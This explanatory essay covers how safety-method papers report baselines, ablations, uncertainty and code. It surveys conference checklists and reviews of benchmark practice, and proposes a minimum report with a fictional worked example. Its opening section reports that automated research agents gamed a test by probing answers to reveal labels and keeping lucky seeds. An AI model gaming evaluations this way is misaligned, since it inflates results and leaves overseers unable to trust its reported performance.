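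The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Agents also changed their answers to individual questions to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the company detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test.

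Testing on new datasets gave a better indication of how much of the gain was real. The agents had developed their methods on a task about people's preferences between chat answers. With its settings retuned, the winning method scored 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still about double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on math but made the results on code worse. The winning method was clearly useful, but how much it helped depended on the task.

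The gain did not carry over in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical account as a method that had scored 0.78, not the one that reached 0.97.

The failed trial doesn't prove that the original score was luck. The method uses the strong model's own preferences between answers to correct the weak model's labels, and those preferences were too faint to help on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to develop them.

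## What should a paper report, and how often is it reported?

Readers can correct a reported gain for noise, selection or a weak baseline only if the paper gives the necessary figures. They can't make a paired comparison from two percentages alone, or adjust a winning score for selection without knowing how many variants the researchers tried. Several groups have written reporting standards, but none covers everything a reader of a safety-method paper needs.

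### Four reporting standards

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions and rejects papers that leave it out. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two of justification. A justified "no" is usually acceptable, for example when a paper leaves out error bars because they would take too much computing.

Authors who report error bars should explain how they calculated them and which sources of variation the bars cover. Releasing code is optional, but authors who release it should include scripts for the baselines as well as the new method. Authors should also disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, which gives readers a rough idea of how much failed work preceded the result. The checklist has no question about ablations or how authors tuned their baselines.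 ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language technology, also has a checklist and rejects submissions that systematically fail to answer it properly.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning as a tool, for example to predict how children's lives will turn out. It isn't meant for research on machine learning methods, such as a typical NeurIPS paper, but Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues think parts of it could help there too, including the item on baselines. Under that item, authors should justify their choice of baselines and explain how they trained and optimized them. Other items cover data, code, a script that reproduces every result, and uncertainty estimates, but none covers ablations. The checklist is voluntary unless a journal adopts it.

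The other two standards concern tests of finished models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for the reports in which AI companies describe a new model's safety tests. They cover benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers should give confidence intervals and the number of runs, and either report ablations or state that they did none. "Ablation" here means testing the model under different conditions, such as with and without its safeguards. This can show what the safeguards achieve together but not which of them matter. The preferred baseline is the score of human experts, so a developer could meet every criterion without testing whether a simpler safeguard would have worked as well.

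OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends how outside groups should test the most advanced models. When they compare two systems, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choose the surrounding software in advance. The budget matters because in one AISI test a tenfold increase improved performance by up to 59%. They should also check for successes that exploit a shortcut. METR, an independent evaluator, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting such successes. The playbook makes no recommendation on ablations, error bars or releasing code.

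| Standard | Written for | Binding? | Baselines | Ablations | Uncertainty | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Conference papers, including method papers | Yes, on authors who submit | Scripts, if authors release code | No | Yes, or a reason for omitting it | Encouraged |
| REFORMS | Science that uses machine learning | Only if a journal adopts it | Yes, including how authors optimized them | No | Yes | Yes |
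| STREAM | Developers' chemical and biological tests | No | Human experts or another reference point | Test conditions only | Yes | No |
| OpenAI playbook | Outside tests of advanced models | No | A shared setup for comparisons | No | No | No |

The NeurIPS checklist is the only one of the four standards that is binding for method papers, and it doesn't call for a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. A reviewer may still ask for one, since NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider whether the evidence supports a paper's claims. Papers that are only posted online don't have to follow any of the four.

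### What papers report in practice

Most papers that introduce a benchmark give no measure of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what its developers meant it to measure. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Researchers who introduce a benchmark may also feel less need for a statistical test than those who claim that one method beats another.

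The 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues examined also typically report a single failure rate without a confidence interval. Only 34% state which risks they cover. Just 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for doing so.

Yu and colleagues also suggest weighting each failure rate by how common that kind of request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

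For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful content and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, the two categories made up 0.14% and 5.93% of requests. The formula, which multiplies a category's share of requests by the fraction not refused, gives 0.007% for hateful content and 0.9% for sexual content, about 130 times as high. The paper's table wrongly lists 0.12% for sexual content instead of 0.9%, and 1.15% for violence instead of 0.15%. Readers can correct both errors because the table includes the refusal rates and the shares of requests.

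Benchmark code is often missing or does not run without changes. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination from November 2022 to November 2024. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the code, allowing up to four hours for setup and debugging. They found that 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification and 16% had flawless installation guides. The 39% seems to be 12 of all 31 benchmarks, although only 27 had public code. If so, 44% of those 27 ran without modification.

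Benchmark code that needs repairs can also make results harder to compare. Some benchmarks rely on OpenAI's software library without specifying a version, and a major update to that library broke older code. Users may repair the same benchmark differently and get different scores.

Chu and colleagues also looked at 382 other papers on the same three topics, a group closer to the typical safety-method paper. Only 44% had public code, compared with 87% of the benchmark papers. The true share may be higher, because the researchers searched for code through a single index. But they took the papers from curated lists of safety research, so less prominent papers may share code even less often.

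None of these reviews counted how many safety-method papers tune their baselines or compare methods on matched data. The closest thing to a count of ablations is a small survey of layered defenses by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, in which most of the defenses had some test of their individual parts.

Reports from AI companies are also uneven. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which didn't exist when the reports were written. Of the 23 criteria in the overall count, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. All three companies used some form of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without a human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline without confidence intervals. These were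 among the most detailed reports at the time, so the industry average was probably worse.

More detail alone wouldn't make the reports comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no single broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the most advanced models. Developers assume different attackers, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges.

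### A minimum report for a safety method

Nine items would give readers of a safety-method paper most of what they need. Several of them require no new experiments.

1. **The untreated model and a trivial policy.** The first shows how much the score changed, and the second shows what indiscriminate refusal would have achieved.
2. **A tuned simple baseline and its tuning budget.** Readers need the number of settings the authors tried for each method to judge whether the new method won because it received more effort.
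3. **A matched-data ablation.** Training on the same data by a standard method separates the effect of the new idea from the effect of the data.
4. **Headroom.** A tie means little if the benchmark couldn't have shown a difference. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models choose one answer. When the test's developer required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated.
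5. **Paired intervals over several seeds.** These show whether the gain is larger than the variation between prompts and between training runs.
6. **The number of variants tried.** Readers can use it to estimate how much luck contributed to the best score.
7. **A held-out test.** A method may have adapted to the benchmark its developers used.
8. **Over-refusal and capability costs.** A safer model may also be less useful.
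9. **Code and raw outputs.** Others can then repeat the training, or rescore the same answers with a different judge.

The table gives most of these items for the worked example. The whole example is fictional, and † marks figures invented for this table.

| Model | Versions tried | Harmful compliance | Headroom closed | Harmful compliance, held-out test | Over-refusal | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
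| Untreated | none | 20% | 0% | 18%† | 2%† | 62%† |
| Refuse everything | none | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Written instruction | 20† | 14%† | 30%† | 13%† | 8%† | 62%† |
| New data, ordinary fine-tuning | 20† | 9% | 55% | 10%† | 4%† | 61%† |
| New data, new loss function | 35† | 8% | 60% | 10%† | 6%† | 61%† |

Suppose the group used 200 separate requests to choose among the versions, then trained each of the two final methods with five seeds. The last two rows are therefore averages over the five seeds. The 35 versions of the new loss include 15 that the group abandoned early.

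Calculating the intervals takes a few more invented figures. Suppose that, of the 400 requests, 56 are carried out by only the untreated model and 8 by only the model with the new loss. As before, the two trained models disagree on 3% of requests, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points across seeds. The new loss then improves on the untreated model by 12 points (95% interval about 8 to 16) and on ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to +3.6).

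For the ninth item, which doesn't fit in a results table, the group would publish its scripts and every model's result for each request, and let an independent reviewer read the harmful answers.

These results support the new data much more than the new loss function. The new loss's 1-point lead could be noise, and it disappears on the held-out test. The group also tried 15 more versions of the new loss than of ordinary fine-tuning. On 250 harmless requests, the new loss led to 15 refusals and ordinary fine-tuning to 10, a difference too small to interpret. The group could fairly claim that training on its data roughly halves harmful compliance and works better than a written instruction, but not that the new loss function helps.

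### Objections to a stricter standard

Small groups may not have enough compute for all this. Without the baseline and the extra seeds, the worked example would have taken 35 training runs. Tuning the ordinary fine-tuning baseline adds 20 runs and the extra seeds add 8, an increase of 80%. If each run takes 30 minutes, as in the automated study by Chen and colleagues, the additional runs take 14 hours. That is manageable for a small model, but an 80% increase could be prohibitive for a large one.

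Reporting headroom, the number of variants tried and the result of each request costs almost nothing, so a group that can't afford the extra runs can still do it. The group can then limit its claim to what it tested, for example by saying only that one trained model scored better than another.

Baselines could take less work to build if a language model wrote them, as one did for Ellington and colleagues. A reviewer could generate them this way, which would help because authors have little incentive to strengthen the methods they hope to beat. Someone would still have to check that an automatically written safety baseline doesn't just refuse every request.

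Checklists seem to change some habits, though authors may still treat them as a formality. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study which found that about half of NeurIPS papers came with code and data in 2018, and over 75% did in 2019, after the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but didn't require sharing them. Other changes in the field may explain part of the increase. A promise to share data is also less reliable than releasing it with the paper. In 1,792 biomedical papers, the authors had stated that they would share their data on request, but 93% didn't when researchers asked.

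Even public code may not work, as Chu and colleagues found, and checking it is slow. Kapoor and colleagues describe a special issue of a sociology journal whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Software can help with simpler checks. In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language-model assistant that compares authors' checklist answers with their paper, but warned that such models can misread complex content.

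It is better to ask authors for numbers and files than for yes-or-no answers. An author can tick "yes" for "appropriate baselines" without much thought, but has to run an experiment to fill in the baseline's score. Authors can still report a false number, but that is more serious than a careless tick, and others can check the number if they have the raw outputs. Bean and colleagues recommend that authors explain any skipped items in an appendix, so that readers can at least see what is missing.

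Strict comparisons could also end promising work too early, because a new idea may have had only a few months of development while its competitors have had years. Sparse autoencoders, for example, did badly at steering at first but much better once researchers improved how they selected features. If publication had depended on beating the best baseline, researchers might never have made that improvement.

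Authors can report a baseline without beating it. NeurIPS lets them submit a paper as "Concept & Feasibility", for risky ideas with preliminary results, or as "Negative Results", and reviewers must judge the paper by the type its authors chose. The conference expects the bar for both types to be high, so a promising method that loses to a simple baseline may still be hard to publish. Leaving out the comparison would make the paper easier to publish, but other researchers would not know how much the method must improve to be useful.

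The strongest objection for safety research is that some data are dangerous to release. Attackers can use a set of successful jailbreaks with the model's answers, for example. Some researchers already release too much. Chu and colleagues found benchmarks whose public files include successful jailbreak responses without a warning or access control, and only 6% of the benchmarks came with ethical guidance.

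Most of the minimum report, including baseline scores, seeds and the number of variants, contains nothing an attacker could use. Researchers can also publish the results for individual requests if they replace each request with a number and each answer with "complied" or "refused". This is enough for a paired comparison, but readers need the text of the answers to check the judge.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing material that has to stay private to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that party. In a method paper, the third party could label a random sample of answers from the treated and untreated models and report how often the judge was right on each. This takes time, and a small group may struggle to find a willing institute, but another research group could do the same work under a confidentiality agreement.
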